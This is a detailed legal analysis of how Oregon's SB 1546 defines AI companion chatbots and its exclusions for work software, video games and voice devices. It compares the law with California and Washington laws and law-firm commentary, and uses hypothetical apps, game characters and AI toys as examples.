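| A recipe chatbot that could keep up a friendship, but in practice only discusses food | Yes | No | No |
| A recipe chatbot that, after a faulty update, starts asking returning users about their loneliness and discussing it for days | Yes | Yes | Probably not, unless the maker decides to keep the behavior |
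| A friendship app on the day it launches, before any user has returned | Yes | Not yet | Yes |

The test for a companion cannot depend only on how a system actually behaves. The friendship app, for example, must have a suicide protocol in place before launch, so it must be possible to classify the app before anyone has used it, when the only evidence is its design.

A chatbot's behavior will still matter a lot in court, because a plaintiff starts with transcripts rather than the company's plans. If a chatbot remembered users' earlier answers and asked thousands of them tender questions about their feelings, a judge or jury could infer that the company intended this. The Future of Privacy Forum's warning is sound for such a chatbot, whatever the company calls it.

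Its comparison also predates a further California law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes that law as a substantial expansion of the state's protections.

### Behavior that comes from training or from users

A company might train its model on users' ratings, and users might give higher ratings to replies that end with a question about the user's feelings. The model would then often produce such questions, even though nobody at the company wrote an instruction to include them. No court has decided whether such behavior is "designed".

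The company would say that design requires a purpose and that it only wanted helpful answers. It could point out that a car can be noisy without being designed to make noise. The plaintiff would say that companies design chatbots by training them, so choosing what to reward is a design decision even if its effects are hard to predict. Her argument becomes much stronger if the company noticed the questions in testing, saw that they brought users back, and kept them for that reason, because the behavior is then a feature regardless of how it began. It would be hard to call the questions designed if the company noticed them and tried to train them out.

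The definition does not specify whose design counts. Baker Botts warns that vendors' updates can add personalization and emotional engagement that the business using the chatbot never approved. Under the approach in the Illinois case, not knowing about the change would not help the business, because the manufacturer's design determines what the product is. A business that licenses a plain model and instructs it to act as a devoted boyfriend has also designed a companion, even though it did not train the model.

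Users can also turn a chatbot into something its maker did not plan. A widower might instruct a writing assistant to speak as his late wife and ask him every night whether he is sleeping. The relationship was his idea, not the maker's, and because he requested the nightly question, it is hard to call it unsolicited. The case is different if the maker supplies the means, for example a form in which users choose a partner's name, temperament and shared memories, because users are then filling in the details of a relationship the product was built to simulate. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT fall between these two cases and need separate treatment.

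### Remembering the user

The first behavior is retaining information from earlier interactions or sessions, and from the user's preferences, to personalize the conversation and encourage "ongoing engagement". For example, an app might record a user's divorce and mention it the following week. A bank's chat logs don't meet this criterion if the bank keeps them only for its auditors, because it isn't using them to personalize conversations or bring customers back.

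The law is less clear on whether memory within one session is enough. Almost every chatbot keeps track of the current conversation to answer follow-up questions. The text refers to "prior interactions or user sessions", and a plaintiff could argue that a message sent ten minutes ago is a prior interaction. If so, nearly all chatbots would retain information, and only the purposes for which they retain it would narrow the test. The Future of Privacy Forum takes the phrase to mean memory across sessions. That reading fits better with a "sustained" relationship, although the distinction between one session and several would be unclear if a single conversation ran for weeks.

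The text also joins earlier interactions and preferences with "and", so the maker of an app that remembers past conversations but has no settings page might argue that the app doesn't meet the definition because it retains no preferences. That argument is weak if the app learns from conversation that a user hates small talk and adjusts accordingly, because a dislike of small talk is also a preference.

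### Asking unprompted emotional questions

The system must ask "unprompted or unsolicited questions" that do not directly respond to the user's input and that "suggest or concern emotional topics". This is likely to be the most disputed of the three behaviors, because the law defines neither "unprompted" nor "emotional topics".

In SB 1546, "unprompted" must describe the conversation as the user sees it. A language model produces text only after receiving some input, even if that input is a hidden instruction sent by a timer, so the technical meaning of the word would leave nothing for the law to cover. The text also refers to "user input", which does not include the timer's instruction.

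A few exchanges show the range:

| What the user does | What the chatbot asks | Unprompted and emotional? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the app is closed | Whether she is still upset about the funeral | Yes |
| Asks for tomorrow's weather | Whether she feels less lonely than last night | Yes |
| Writes that she had a terrible day | What happened | Probably not: the question responds to her message |
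| Writes that she failed her exam | Whether her parents make her feel worthless | Disputable: it follows from her message but opens a new subject |
| Turns on a daily mood check, which was off | How she feels today | Emotional, but she asked for it |
| Nothing; the app is closed | Whether she wants to reorder coffee | Unprompted, but not emotional |

With the mood check, a maker might get around the law by having users request the questions. This would work best if the feature stayed off until the user turned it on. If the maker ticked the box in advance or buried the consent in the terms of service, the user would hardly have solicited the questions.

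"Emotional topics" could mean feelings, such as sadness or love, or any subject that tends to stir them, such as illness, divorce or debt. The verb "suggest" supports the wider meaning, since a question about how the hospital visit went may well suggest fear without mentioning it. But almost any subject upsets someone, so a test that covered them all would exclude nothing. A judge would probably consider whether the question invites a fact, as in "Which ward is your father in?", or a personal disclosure, as in "How are you holding up?"

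### Sustaining a personal dialog

The third behavior is keeping up an "ongoing dialog" on matters "personal to the user". A conversation about a failing marriage that the user resumes every few days is clearly ongoing, unlike a single answer to a question about acne.

"Personal to the user" can refer to private matters, such as health, family and sex, or to anything that relates to a particular person, such as a shoe size or an order number. The second meaning would cover most customer accounts. The first fits the surrounding words better, since a conversation about order numbers does little to simulate friendship.

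Role-play is harder to classify. A user who plays a knight in a fictional kingdom for months is having an ongoing dialog, but if the other characters only discuss the war, the dialog is not about matters personal to her. It may become personal if she has the knight express her own grief, or if a character courts her under her own name. A maker that expects this and builds the game to encourage it would struggle to argue that the dialog is pure fiction.

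### Shopping, loans and new employees

*Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, makes the fullest argument that ordinary business chatbots might qualify as companions. It notes that many shopping chatbots recognize returning customers, which arguably meets the memory requirement. If the dialog is also ongoing, whether the chatbot shows the third behavior depends only on what "personal to the user" means. A chatbot may also ask unprompted questions to improve service, and whether these count toward the definition depends on whether their topic is emotional.

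The firm then asks whether buying clothes or applying for a loan could be an emotional or personal topic. It also asks whether a court would consider the general nature of the subject or how a particular user treats it. Under the second approach, a customer's exclamation points might help make a purchase an emotional topic.

These are fair questions about undefined words, but a chatbot that displays all three behaviors is a companion only if its maker also designed it to simulate a relationship through them. A clothing store's chatbot that remembers a customer's size to sell her a shirt that fits isn't designed to seem like a friend. Nor is a bank's chatbot that asks a loan applicant whether repayments worry him and spends a month discussing his income to decide whether to lend to him.

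The design requirement also largely answers the question about exclamation points. The definition classifies systems, and an operator has to know the classification before its first Oregon user arrives, so one excited customer cannot turn a store's chatbot into a companion. The classification depends on the kinds of questions and conversations the maker built the system to produce, although the way users typically respond may be evidence of that.

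The same answer applies to Baker Botts, which calls the three behaviors a "three-prong test" and suggests that an onboarding assistant could pass it by asking new employees how they are adjusting. The firm quotes the design requirement but does not apply it to the assistant. Miller Nash makes a different error in *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* (2026), which describes companions as systems that simulate a relationship and retain information to personalize it, without mentioning design or the other two behaviors.

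Troutman's worry about litigation is harder to dismiss, because a plaintiff can impose costs without winning at trial. At the start of a case, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. A plaintiff who plausibly alleges that a store meant its chatbot to befriend her may therefore get access to the store's files, which hold the best evidence of design, and the store may prefer to settle. This gives companies a reason to record the purpose of their chatbots' memory and follow-up questions.

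Some stores would rightly have difficulty under the law. A store might give its chatbot a name and a life story, instruct it to become each customer's closest confidante, and have it ask a customer about her breakup on nights when she tends to shop. The main definition covers this chatbot because it simulates friendship, even though the store's aim is to sell dresses. The store would have to rely on the exclusion for customer service and on a generous reading of the word "solely".

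### One app in three versions

A hypothetical app called Juniper meets every part of the definition:

| Requirement | How Juniper meets it |
|---|---|
| Technology | It runs on a language model that its maker licenses from another company |
| Design to simulate a relationship | New users choose a friend or a partner, and the maker instructs the model to act like someone who has known them for years |
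| Memory | A database stores users' tastes and troubles, and the app brings them up later so that users feel known and return |
| Unprompted emotional questions | Every evening, the app asks about something painful, such as whether a user is still hurt by her quarrel with her sister |
| Personal dialog | They discuss the quarrel for weeks |

Juniper's maker can make only the grammatical argument that another company designed the model for general use. A court would reject this argument if it applied the design requirement to the system rather than the model.

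If Juniper's maker changed the app to delete each conversation when the session ends, it would probably no longer be a companion, even if it still asked the user whether she is lonely and told her that it loves her. A plaintiff might argue that the app retains her earlier messages until the session closes, or that it stores her choice of a partner over a friend. But under the first argument, almost every chatbot would meet the memory requirement, and a stored choice is a preference without any information from earlier interactions. Without companion status, Juniper's maker would need no suicide protocol under SB 1546, even for a teenager who confides in the app every night. This result fits poorly with the law's aims, but it follows from the committee's decision to require all three behaviors.

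In the last version, the maker restores the memory and removes the unprompted questions. Juniper sends no evening messages and is instructed not to raise emotional subjects first. When the user writes that her sister is still not speaking to her, the app recalls the quarrel and asks how she is coping. If that question is a direct response to her message, this version is not a companion either. The plaintiff would argue that the user reported a fact and did not invite a question about her feelings, and a judge could agree.

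The change also has to work in practice. A model trained to be warm may keep asking emotional questions despite its instructions. The maker can credibly say that it did not design the app to ask them if its tests find only one such question in every 500 conversations and it keeps trying to prevent them. But if it releases the app after finding them in half of all test conversations, a court may conclude that it wrote the instructions only to avoid liability.

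## The exclusion for customer service and other work software

Software that meets the main definition is still not an AI companion if an exclusion covers it. Juniper, an app sold as a friend or partner, is unlikely to qualify for an exclusion. The clothing store's chatbot, which acts like a friend to customers, is more likely to qualify, because section 1(1)(a)(B)(i) of the act excludes software that "operates solely for the purpose of" certain kinds of work.

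### The listed purposes

The Oregon Legislature's enrolled text lists these purposes, in this order:

- customer service or support
- help with caring for patients or residents in a facility
- education
- financial services or education
- business operations
- productivity
- analysis of information
- internal research
- technical assistance

The exclusion applies whether or not the software can take in and produce natural language, so a support chatbot does not lose the exclusion merely because it converses well.

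The act defines none of these purposes, and "business operations" is the hardest to interpret. It probably means the work of running a company, such as hiring, scheduling and billing. It cannot mean everything a business does to make money, because that would exclude Juniper, which its maker runs to make money. It is unclear whether the term also includes sales and marketing.

The second "education" probably came from Washington State's *House Bill 2225* (2026), which was filed six weeks before Oregon's February amendment. The bill excluded systems used solely for "financial services, financial education" and several other purposes. If an Oregon drafter shortened that pair to "financial services or education", "financial" was meant to describe both nouns. The Washington bill also listed three behaviors very close to Oregon's, so Oregon's drafters may have worked from it as well as from New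 York's law, though no known record confirms this.

On that reading, the second "education" means teaching people about money. The first "education" already covers such teaching, so Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) omits nothing by listing education once. The repetition would matter only if a judge narrowed the first "education" to teaching by schools so that the second would add something. That would be a large consequence to draw from an apparent mistake, because a language-learning app for adults might then lose the exclusion.

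### When the exclusion matters

A company should start with the main definition, because software that lacks any of the three behaviors, or that nobody designed to simulate a relationship, is outside the law even without an exclusion. For example, an airline's chatbot that rebooks flights and tells jokes to children is not a companion, so whether joke-telling counts as customer service has no legal effect.

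The exclusion therefore matters only for software that is designed to simulate a relationship and does so through all three behaviors. If simulating a relationship always counted as a separate purpose, no such software could operate "solely" for work, and the exclusion would never apply. Under ORS 174.010, judges must give effect to every provision where they can, which suggests that a simulated relationship can be a means to a listed purpose. For example, a care home might give residents a tablet with a talkative character that remembers their grandchildren and asks whether they are lonely. The character is designed as a companion, but the home could fairly say that it runs the software only to support resident care.

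A plaintiff could reply that the exclusion was written for an earlier, broader definition. The list took its final form in the -1 amendment, when a chatbot needed only one of the three behaviors to meet the definition. Once all three were required, the exclusion became mostly redundant, so a court need not read it broadly to keep it useful. This is a good reason not to read the exclusion broadly, but the care home does not need a broad reading, because keeping residents company is an ordinary part of caring for them.

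### Serving two listed purposes

A very strict reading of "solely for the purpose of" would allow only one purpose per product. Under that reading, a bank's chatbot that answers questions about a lost card (customer support) and helps customers apply for loans (financial services) would lose the exclusion, even though each use qualifies on its own.

A court is unlikely to accept this. Oregon's general rules for reading statutes let the singular include the plural, and the listed purposes overlap so much that most work software serves several. A program that summarizes sales reports, for example, serves business operations, productivity and information analysis. The sensible reading is that every purpose of the software must be on the list.

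### Whether one emotional feature defeats the exclusion

A chatbot can qualify for the exclusion even if it raises emotional topics and remembers people across sessions. Troutman Pepper Locke asks whether such a chatbot is "solely" performing customer service, but these are two of the three behaviors that define a companion, and software needs the exclusion only if it shows all three. If those behaviors were enough to defeat the exclusion, it could never apply. A plaintiff has to show that the software serves some further purpose, such as keeping users company for its own sake.

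The exclusion for video games supports this reading. It does not cover game software that responds on topics such as mental health and self-harm. The work exclusion, in the same subparagraph, has no such condition, so a judge should hesitate to add one. Under this reading, a customer service chatbot can respond kindly to a customer who mentions her depression and still qualify for the exclusion.

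It is harder to say how much of an unlisted purpose defeats the exclusion. On the strictest reading of "solely", a support chatbot would lose the exclusion if its operator wanted it to provide even a little companionship. The U.S. Supreme Court read a similar phrase slightly less strictly in *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), which concerned a tax exemption for organizations operated "exclusively" for educational and similar purposes. It held that one substantial unlisted purpose destroys the exemption, however many educational purposes the organization also has. An Oregon judge would not have to follow a federal tax case, but the approach would work well here. Under it, a tutoring program that wishes students a happy birthday would keep the exclusion, but one with a "just talk to me" mode that many students use every night would probably lose it.

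### The operator's aim or the actual use

California's law excludes a bot "used only for" work. Oregon's excludes one that "operates solely for the purpose of" work, but it is unclear whether the phrase refers to what the operator intends or to what the software does in practice.

An operator would argue that a purpose is something a person has, so the operator's own aim determines whether the exclusion applies. Otherwise, a bank could lose the exclusion because a lonely customer told its chatbot about his divorce every night. The bank also has to know before launch, when there is no actual use to examine, whether the exclusion applies.

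A plaintiff would point out that legislators wrote "designed" in the main definition and "operates" in the exclusion, and courts usually presume that different words have different meanings. "Operates" refers to what the software does in use. If people use a tutoring app mostly as a confidant, it does not operate solely for education, even if its maker intended it to.

A court would probably infer the chatbot's purpose from how the operator runs it: what it is instructed to do, what the operator measures, and how the operator reacts when people use it for something else. Neither the stated aim nor actual use works well as the only test, because a company could escape the first by writing "for customer service only" in its terms of use, and the second would make its legal duties depend on what customers chose to do with the chatbot. A support team has a good case for the exclusion if it judges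 its chatbot by how many problems it solves. The case is weaker if the team judges it by how many minutes customers spend talking, especially if the team knows that much of the talk is about loneliness.

### Ending a lawsuit early

Troutman Pepper Locke also asks whether a plaintiff could survive a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment by arguing that a chatbot was not "solely" performing customer service. Based on that word alone, a plaintiff often could.

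Suppose a phone company's support chatbot asks a widow how she is coping with her first Christmas alone, and she sues. Her complaint quotes the question and alleges that the company wanted the chatbot to provide companionship. If the company has the burden of proving the exclusion, a judge could dismiss the case on that ground only if her complaint showed that the exclusion applied. The company could seek summary judgment after the parties exchange evidence, but a judge grants it only when no important fact is in real dispute. A company's purpose is easy to dispute, since one manager may have written about faster refunds and another about emotional loyalty.

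The company has a better chance of ending the case early by arguing from the main definition than by arguing about "solely." The widow must also allege facts suggesting that somebody designed the chatbot to simulate a relationship, and one kind question at Christmas does not suggest that. MultiState expects private lawsuits to test whether customer-service AI can be a companion, and the main definition would be the stronger defense in those cases too.

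### Baker Botts's examples

Baker Botts warns about five kinds of business tool, and says the boundary is unclear for tools that gained personalization and emotional engagement through vendor updates. It accepts that "basic customer service bots" fall outside the law. But it never mentions that the exclusion also names patient care, education and financial services, the fields in which three of its five tools operate. As the firm describes them, all five are probably outside the law:

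| Tool | Main definition | Listed purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient portal for appointments that adds wellness check-ins | Not met, unless someone designed it to seem like a friend | Patient care in a facility; customer support |
| Financial planner that asks about life goals across sessions | Not met: it asks in order to make a plan | Financial services |
| HR assistant that asks new hires how they are adjusting | Not met: it asks in order to help them settle into the job | Business operations |
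| University tutoring bot | Not met if its friendliness only helps students learn | Education |
| Retailer's support bot that follows up on purchases | Not met: few such questions are even emotional | Customer service or support |

The **patient portal** comes closest to the main definition. Its weekly question about a patient's mood is unprompted and emotional, it remembers the answers, and health is a personal matter. But it isn't designed to simulate a relationship. A vendor could change that by having a character run the check-ins and tell patients that she has missed them. The hospital would then need the exclusion, and could argue that patients who feel known are more likely to report their symptoms. Calling the character a nurse could violate another Oregon law, HB 2748, which Troutman Pepper Locke describes as aimed at stopping AI from posing as a human, particularly a nurse.

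For the financial planner, the firm's warning goes well beyond the law's text. The planner has to ask whether a client wants children in order to plan her finances for the next thirty years, even though the question is personal and perhaps emotional. The exclusion should cover the planner as long as its conversations serve the client's finances, even if its maker designed it to feel like a trusted friend. The exclusion would no longer apply if the planner kept a divorced client talking about his loneliness long after his plan was finished.

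The exclusion covers the HR assistant if it asks how new hires are adjusting so it can send them the right training or tell a manager about a problem. A harder case is an employer that gives staff an AI "work friend" to confide in about anything, at any hour. The employer could argue that happier staff resign less often, which helps its operations, but the same argument would cover any companion app an employer bought for its staff. A court could reasonably decide that onboarding counts as "business operations" and that the work friend does not.

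Baker Botts calls the university's tool an "AI tutoring companion", but that label does not determine whether it is a companion under the act. Questions about exam nerves clearly fall within education. The university's case is weaker if it also promotes the bot as company for students who have no friends on campus. Education ordinarily means teaching and learning, not everything that keeps a student enrolled, though the university could argue that lonely students drop out and then cannot learn.

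The **retailer's bot** is the easiest of the five, because asking whether a pair of boots fits is plainly customer service. The clothing store's chatbot is different, because its questions about a customer's breakup do not help her with anything she has bought. The store would have to argue that selling is part of "business operations", and it would probably lose, because a companion app that sells virtual gifts could make the same argument.

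A vendor's update can change a tool's legal status, as Baker Botts warns, and its advice to check what each tool now does is sensible. Mayer Brown likewise suggests that operators audit their chatbots. But new personal or emotional features are not enough by themselves to make a tool a companion, though Baker Botts treats them as if they could be. The updated tool must meet every part of the main definition, and even then the exclusion may still apply.

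An update could also give the software a purpose that the business using it does not share. Suppose the portal's vendor charges by the message and added the affectionate character to make patients write more, while the hospital wants only to schedule and monitor care. The act does not specify whose purpose counts, but "operates" suggests the purpose of whoever runs the software day to day, which favors the hospital. The hospital's argument would be much weaker if the hospital learned what the character was saying and kept it because patients were logging in more often. Whether the hospital, the vendor or both would be the operator is a separate question.

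### Washington's conditions

Washington and Oregon moved in opposite directions while writing their laws. Washington's bill began with the three behaviors and excluded systems "used solely for" work, however they behaved. The version that passed, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes a bot used only for work, provided the bot does not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and produce output "likely to elicit emotional responses". Oregon's bill began with a very broad definition, but the final version uses the three behaviors and puts no such condition on its exclusion for work software.

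In *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill*, an analysis for Troutman, Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) interpret this to mean that a work bot loses the exclusion if it does both things. They say the first part of the condition only restates the definition. That is nearly right, but a bot meets the definition if it can sustain a relationship and meets the condition only if it actually does, so a bot that never does keeps the exclusion. They also criticize the second part because Washington does not define an emotional response or specify how to measure one. A customer is likely to respond emotionally when an ordinary support bot refuses to refund a canceled trip.

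Washington's education exclusion is also much narrower than Oregon's. It covers only "narrowly tailored" tools for school or instructional settings that support specific curriculum goals and do not provide open-ended companionship. A university's tutoring chatbot that remembers a student and chats with her about homesickness would probably not qualify. In Oregon, the university could still rely on the single word "education" if it ran the chatbot only to help her learn.

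Washington has no exclusion for patient care, as Gluck notes, and its final bill dropped the one for financial services. A patient portal or financial planner that builds a relationship with users and stirs their feelings could be a companion in Washington but not in Oregon. Washington's law is probably less likely to cover the HR assistant, because it defines a user as someone who interacts with a chatbot "for personal use". Pinto and Nalaschi conclude that tools for employees are outside that law. Oregon does not define "user", so an employee can be one, and an Oregon employer has to rely on the main definition or the exclusion to keep the tool outside the law.

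The IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, warns that a chatbot meant to build brand loyalty may easily meet Washington's definition of a "companion." Oregon's definition is harder to meet because the chatbot must show all three behaviors and be designed to simulate a relationship. But brand loyalty is not on Oregon's list of work purposes either, so it would not exclude a chatbot that met the definition. Both laws take effect on the same day, so a business that serves both states needs to check its chatbot against each law separately.

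### Wellness, coaching and telehealth apps

Oregon excludes software for patient or resident care only if the care takes place "in a facility". Gluck and Mayer Brown both mention this exclusion but don't discuss that limit, which matters a great deal to health companies that treat people at home.

The act does not define "facility". Another Oregon statute, ORS 442.015, defines a "health care facility" to include hospitals and long-term care facilities. SB 1546 does not refer to that definition, though a judge might look at it for context. In ordinary speech, a facility is a place set up for some purpose, which includes a hospital or care home but not a patient's own home.

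The exclusion is most doubtful for a hospital that uses a chatbot to check on surgical patients after sending them home. The hospital can argue that the check-ins support the surgery it performed in its own building, while the plaintiff can argue that recovery at home is a new stage of care that happens somewhere else. The hospital's argument is good if the chatbot asks about a wound for a week, but it weakens as the chats go on for months and turn to the patient's general happiness.

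A telehealth company whose clinicians and patients are all at home has no facility. It might instead call its patients customers and its chatbot customer support. That argument works for a chatbot that handles bills and bookings, but not for one that provides care. If all care counted as customer support, the words "in a facility" would have no effect.

To qualify for the exclusion, wellness and coaching apps would have to fit under "education" or "productivity". Many will not need it because they do not simulate a relationship. An app that teaches breathing exercises and charts the user's mood is one example. If the app has a character who acts as a caring friend, remembers the user's panic attacks and asks about them every evening, it is probably a companion, and its maker would have to show that the friendship serves only to teach. The maker of a career coach that sticks to interview practice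 could make that case. It would be much harder for the maker of a life coach that discusses the user's marriage, since helping someone through a bad marriage is neither education nor productivity in any usual sense.

The law can therefore treat the same software differently depending on where it is used. The tablet character that keeps care-home residents company probably qualifies for the exclusion, but in a widower's apartment it would probably be an AI companion, and its operator would need a suicide protocol. If the maker sells to both care homes and individuals, a plaintiff might argue that the software does not operate "solely" in facilities, so the care home loses the exclusion. The care home could answer that "operates" refers to each installation, not the whole product line. That reading seems better, because a care home can't control who else buys the software.

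## The exclusions for video games and voice devices

The other two exclusions depend on the product that contains the software. One covers some video game characters, and the other covers some voice devices, such as smart speakers. The game exclusion is so strict that it seldom exempts a character that would otherwise be an AI companion. The device exclusion has few conditions, so it may cover even a device built to act as a friend.

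### What a game character may talk about

The Oregon Legislature's enrolled text sets three conditions for the game exclusion. The software must be part of a video game, provide "interaction only with the features of the video game", and not respond to input on mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other topics unrelated to those features.

SB 1546 does not define "video game". California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does, and its definition requires a screen, so a trivia game on a screenless speaker would not count. The Washington Legislature extended its exclusion to any "gaming system or application", so the case for excluding a helper built into a console is clearer there than in Oregon.

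The Morgan Lewis law firm's client alert *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) says that game features must not "simulate ongoing personal relationships", a condition that neither state's game exclusion contains. In Oregon, a game character can fall in love with the player's character over many hours of play and still be excluded, if the romance is part of the game, never becomes sexually explicit, and doesn't lead into other subjects.

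California's version applies to a bot that "cannot discuss" the three named topics or "maintain a dialogue" on other unrelated ones. Oregon's applies to software that "does not respond" to input on any of them. Oregon's wording is easier to satisfy in that it concerns what the software does, not what a determined player might trick it into doing. But it is stricter on unrelated topics, because a single remark about the weather is arguably a response even if it is too brief to count as maintaining a dialogue.

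"Respond" more plausibly refers to a reply that takes up the topic, since it cannot sensibly mean any output at all. Suppose a player types that she wants to die, and a shopkeeper in the game replies that potions cost ten gold. Literally, the software has responded to input about self-harm. If that were enough to lose the exclusion, a character that accepts typed messages could keep it only by not replying to such input.

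### A shopkeeper, an innkeeper and a suitor

A video game shopkeeper that gives scripted replies to lines players choose from a menu meets all three conditions for the exclusion. Even without the exclusion, it would not count as a companion, because it shows none of the three behaviors that define one.

A video game innkeeper that runs on a language model, remembers the player and talks freely falls outside the exclusion once it discusses the player's exams. That alone does not make it a companion, since it might only chat about whatever players bring up. But it would meet the main definition, and the exclusion would not apply, if the studio built it to act as a friend who remembers that a player's parents are divorcing, asks about it when he logs in, and talks it over with him for weeks.

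Few characters can meet both the definition of a companion and the exclusion for video games, because a companion must discuss matters personal to the user and an excluded character must keep to the game. The most likely exception is a character in a game whose main feature is the relationship with the player. For example, a suitor might court the player under her own name, remember what she tells him, ask whether she missed him while he was at sea, and deflect every subject outside the story. He arguably shows all three behaviors in the definition while keeping to the game, so his studio would need the exclusion.

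### Whether a crisis referral is a response

If the suitor answers a suicidal message only with a referral to the 988 crisis line, that referral may disqualify the studio from the exclusion.

The literal argument is that the software responded because it recognized input about self-harm and replied to it. The act's definition of a companion uses the noun "responses" broadly, in referring to questions that are not "direct responses to user input", and courts usually give related words in one statute the same sense. A referral that follows a suicidal message is a direct response in that sense. The Washington Legislature also used the word this way when it required a crisis protocol to provide "responses that refer users to appropriate crisis resources". Oregon's drafters had California's law available as a model but did not use that law's narrower word, "discuss".

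The studio would answer that responding to input on a topic means joining a conversation about it, and that a referral ends the conversation. California's law supports this distinction, since its reporting rules treat a crisis "referral notification" separately from a chatbot "response about suicidal ideation". Oregon's act also never describes a referral as a response, only as something provided. The studio's strongest argument is the act's purpose. Legislators wanted suicidal users to reach a crisis line, and *Chatbot Companions*, a set of slides presented to the Senate committee, said chatbots should "immediately refer users to crisis services". On the literal reading, a studio would have to ignore a suicidal player to keep its exclusion, because giving her the crisis line's number would count as a response.

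The studio's reading is better, because the exclusion seems meant to keep game characters from becoming confidants, and a bare referral does not make a character one. But the literal reading is defensible, and no court has chosen between them. If the suitor is a companion, the studio takes on all of an operator's duties, including the duty to curb simulated romantic interest when it has reason to think a player is a minor. That would remove most of the game for those players.

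A studio could reduce the risk by having a separate part of the game detect the message, pause play and show the crisis line's details on a plain screen. It could then argue that the suitor's software never responded, though a plaintiff would argue that the detector is part of the same software. Removing the referral to protect the exclusion would be unwise, because most game characters fall outside the main definition and don't need the exclusion.

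### What counts as an excluded voice device

The third exclusion covers a "stand-alone consumer electronic device" if it has either of two functions. It can serve as both a speaker and a "voice command interface", or it can be a "voice-activated virtual assistant".

"Stand-alone" is more workable if it describes a product that people use as a separate object, not as a part or accessory of something else. It could also mean that the device works without any other equipment, but nearly every smart speaker with a conversational model would fail that test because it sends speech to a company's servers. "Consumer electronic device" means a physical product for the public. The other two exclusions begin with the word "software", so the choice of "device" looks deliberate.

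A device needs only one of these functions to qualify for Oregon's exclusion. Sheppard Mullin's *Oregon Joins the AI Companion Wagon* combines the two as "stand-alone speaker devices that act as virtual assistants", which would not cover an assistant in another form, such as a desk lamp that answers questions. California and Washington require both functions, and also require that the device not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or produce output likely to elicit emotional responses.

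Law firms have described even California's version differently. ZwillGen stresses that digital assistants and home devices are excluded only if they cannot engage users emotionally, while Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* reports that they "are not covered". ZwillGen is right, because the law joins the conditions with "and". These terms come from California's 2025 law, which predates the state's further chatbot legislation of September 2026.

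Oregon's exclusion has no third condition because the committee dropped the one in the introduced bill. Morgan Lewis notes this difference from Washington's law, but Mondaq's *Pacific Northwest Leads on AI Companion Regulation* describes both laws as excluding only assistants that "do not build sustained emotional connections". Gluck's comparison lists voice assistants among the exclusions that all three states share, without noting the difference. A device maker that relied on either summary could misjudge its legal position in at least one state.

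### One assistant in three products

Suppose a company designs an assistant to be a friend, and it shows all three behaviors. It remembers a widower's stories, asks at breakfast whether he slept badly again, and talks with him about his wife for months. The company offers the assistant in three forms:

| Product | Oregon | California (2025 law) and Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker in his kitchen | Probably excluded | Not excluded, because it sustains a relationship |
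| App on his phone | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Pendant that listens all day and sends replies to his phone | Probably not excluded | Not excluded |

Surprisingly, the speaker seems to fall within the exclusion. It plays sound and takes spoken commands, and the exclusion has no word such as "solely" that would disqualify a device that also acts as a friend. The widower's lawyer could argue that the act excludes only the device in the kitchen, and that the companion is the assistant on the company's servers. But if the exclusion left out the software that makes a smart speaker work, it would exclude nothing of importance, and Oregon judges try to give every provision some effect. The lawyer might also argue that a device that speaks first at breakfast is not "voice-activated", but that affects only the second function, and the speaker still has the first.

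The exclusion does not cover the phone app, because an app is not a device. The company might reply that the phone is a stand-alone device that acts as a voice-activated assistant. That reading would also exclude Juniper and any other companion app with a microphone, leaving little for the law to cover. The exclusion is better read as covering the phone's own function as an assistant, not every app its owner installs. So the widower could start a conversation on the device in the kitchen, where the company owes him no crisis referral under SB 1546, and continue it on his phone in the hall, where it does. A company that offers both products would probably find it simpler to use one protocol.

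The pendant is hard to call stand-alone because it depends on a phone. It has no speaker, and a microphone that is always on is not obviously voice-activated. An earpiece with its own mobile connection that activates when its owner says its name would fit the exclusion much better, even if both products ran the same model and gave the same replies.

### The talking teddy bear

Legislators heard about conversational toys before they voted on the exclusion. The Oregon Legislature's log shows that Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association was the first outside speaker at the Senate committee's meeting on February 3, 2026. Willamette Week reported that he asked members to imagine that a five-year-old's teddy bear "talked to them, knew their name, and told them what to do". Senator Reynolds, the committee's chair, replied that "we're all pretty much horrified here".

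In *Written Testimony* for the same meeting, McLean (2026), an independent researcher, described toys as part of the market for AI companions. She pointed to the toymaker Mattel's partnership with OpenAI and to Curio, a startup that sells conversational playmates for toddlers.

This history helps both sides. A plaintiff would argue that senators horrified by a talking bear did not mean to exempt it nine days later. A toymaker would argue that the senators knew about such toys and still removed the condition that would have kept a friendly device covered. Hart's official summary gives no reason for the removal, so a judge would have to rely mainly on the text of the law.

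### Whether AI toys are companions

Several toys on sale come close to the main definition. Common Sense Media, which reviews children's media, tested three for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026): Grem, a plush alien from Curio; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a robot. It found that such toys remember conversations, use the child's name and personalize their replies, and that their makers present them as friends or companions. It concluded that the toys create emotional attachment by design. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) quotes Miko's tagline, "Built to be your new best friend".

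That is good evidence of memory and design, but the evidence of unprompted emotional questions is weaker. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), which covers the same tests, reports that the toys may tell children they "love" them and ask about their daily lives. Saying "I love you" is not asking a question, and a question about daily life may not be emotional if it only asks, for example, what the child had for lunch. A plaintiff would need transcripts in which the particular toy asked an emotional question without a cue from the child, such as whether she was sad that her friend had moved away.

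If a toy does meet the definition, its maker has a serious argument that the device exclusion applies. Grem is a physical consumer product with a voice and a microphone, and the exclusion does not mention toys. Common Sense Media counts "voice-activated devices" among AI toys and found that many of them adequately handle commands such as a request for a joke or a song. The maker could also argue that legislators could not have had such products in mind, because every crisis referral must include a hyperlink, which a stuffed animal cannot usefully speak.

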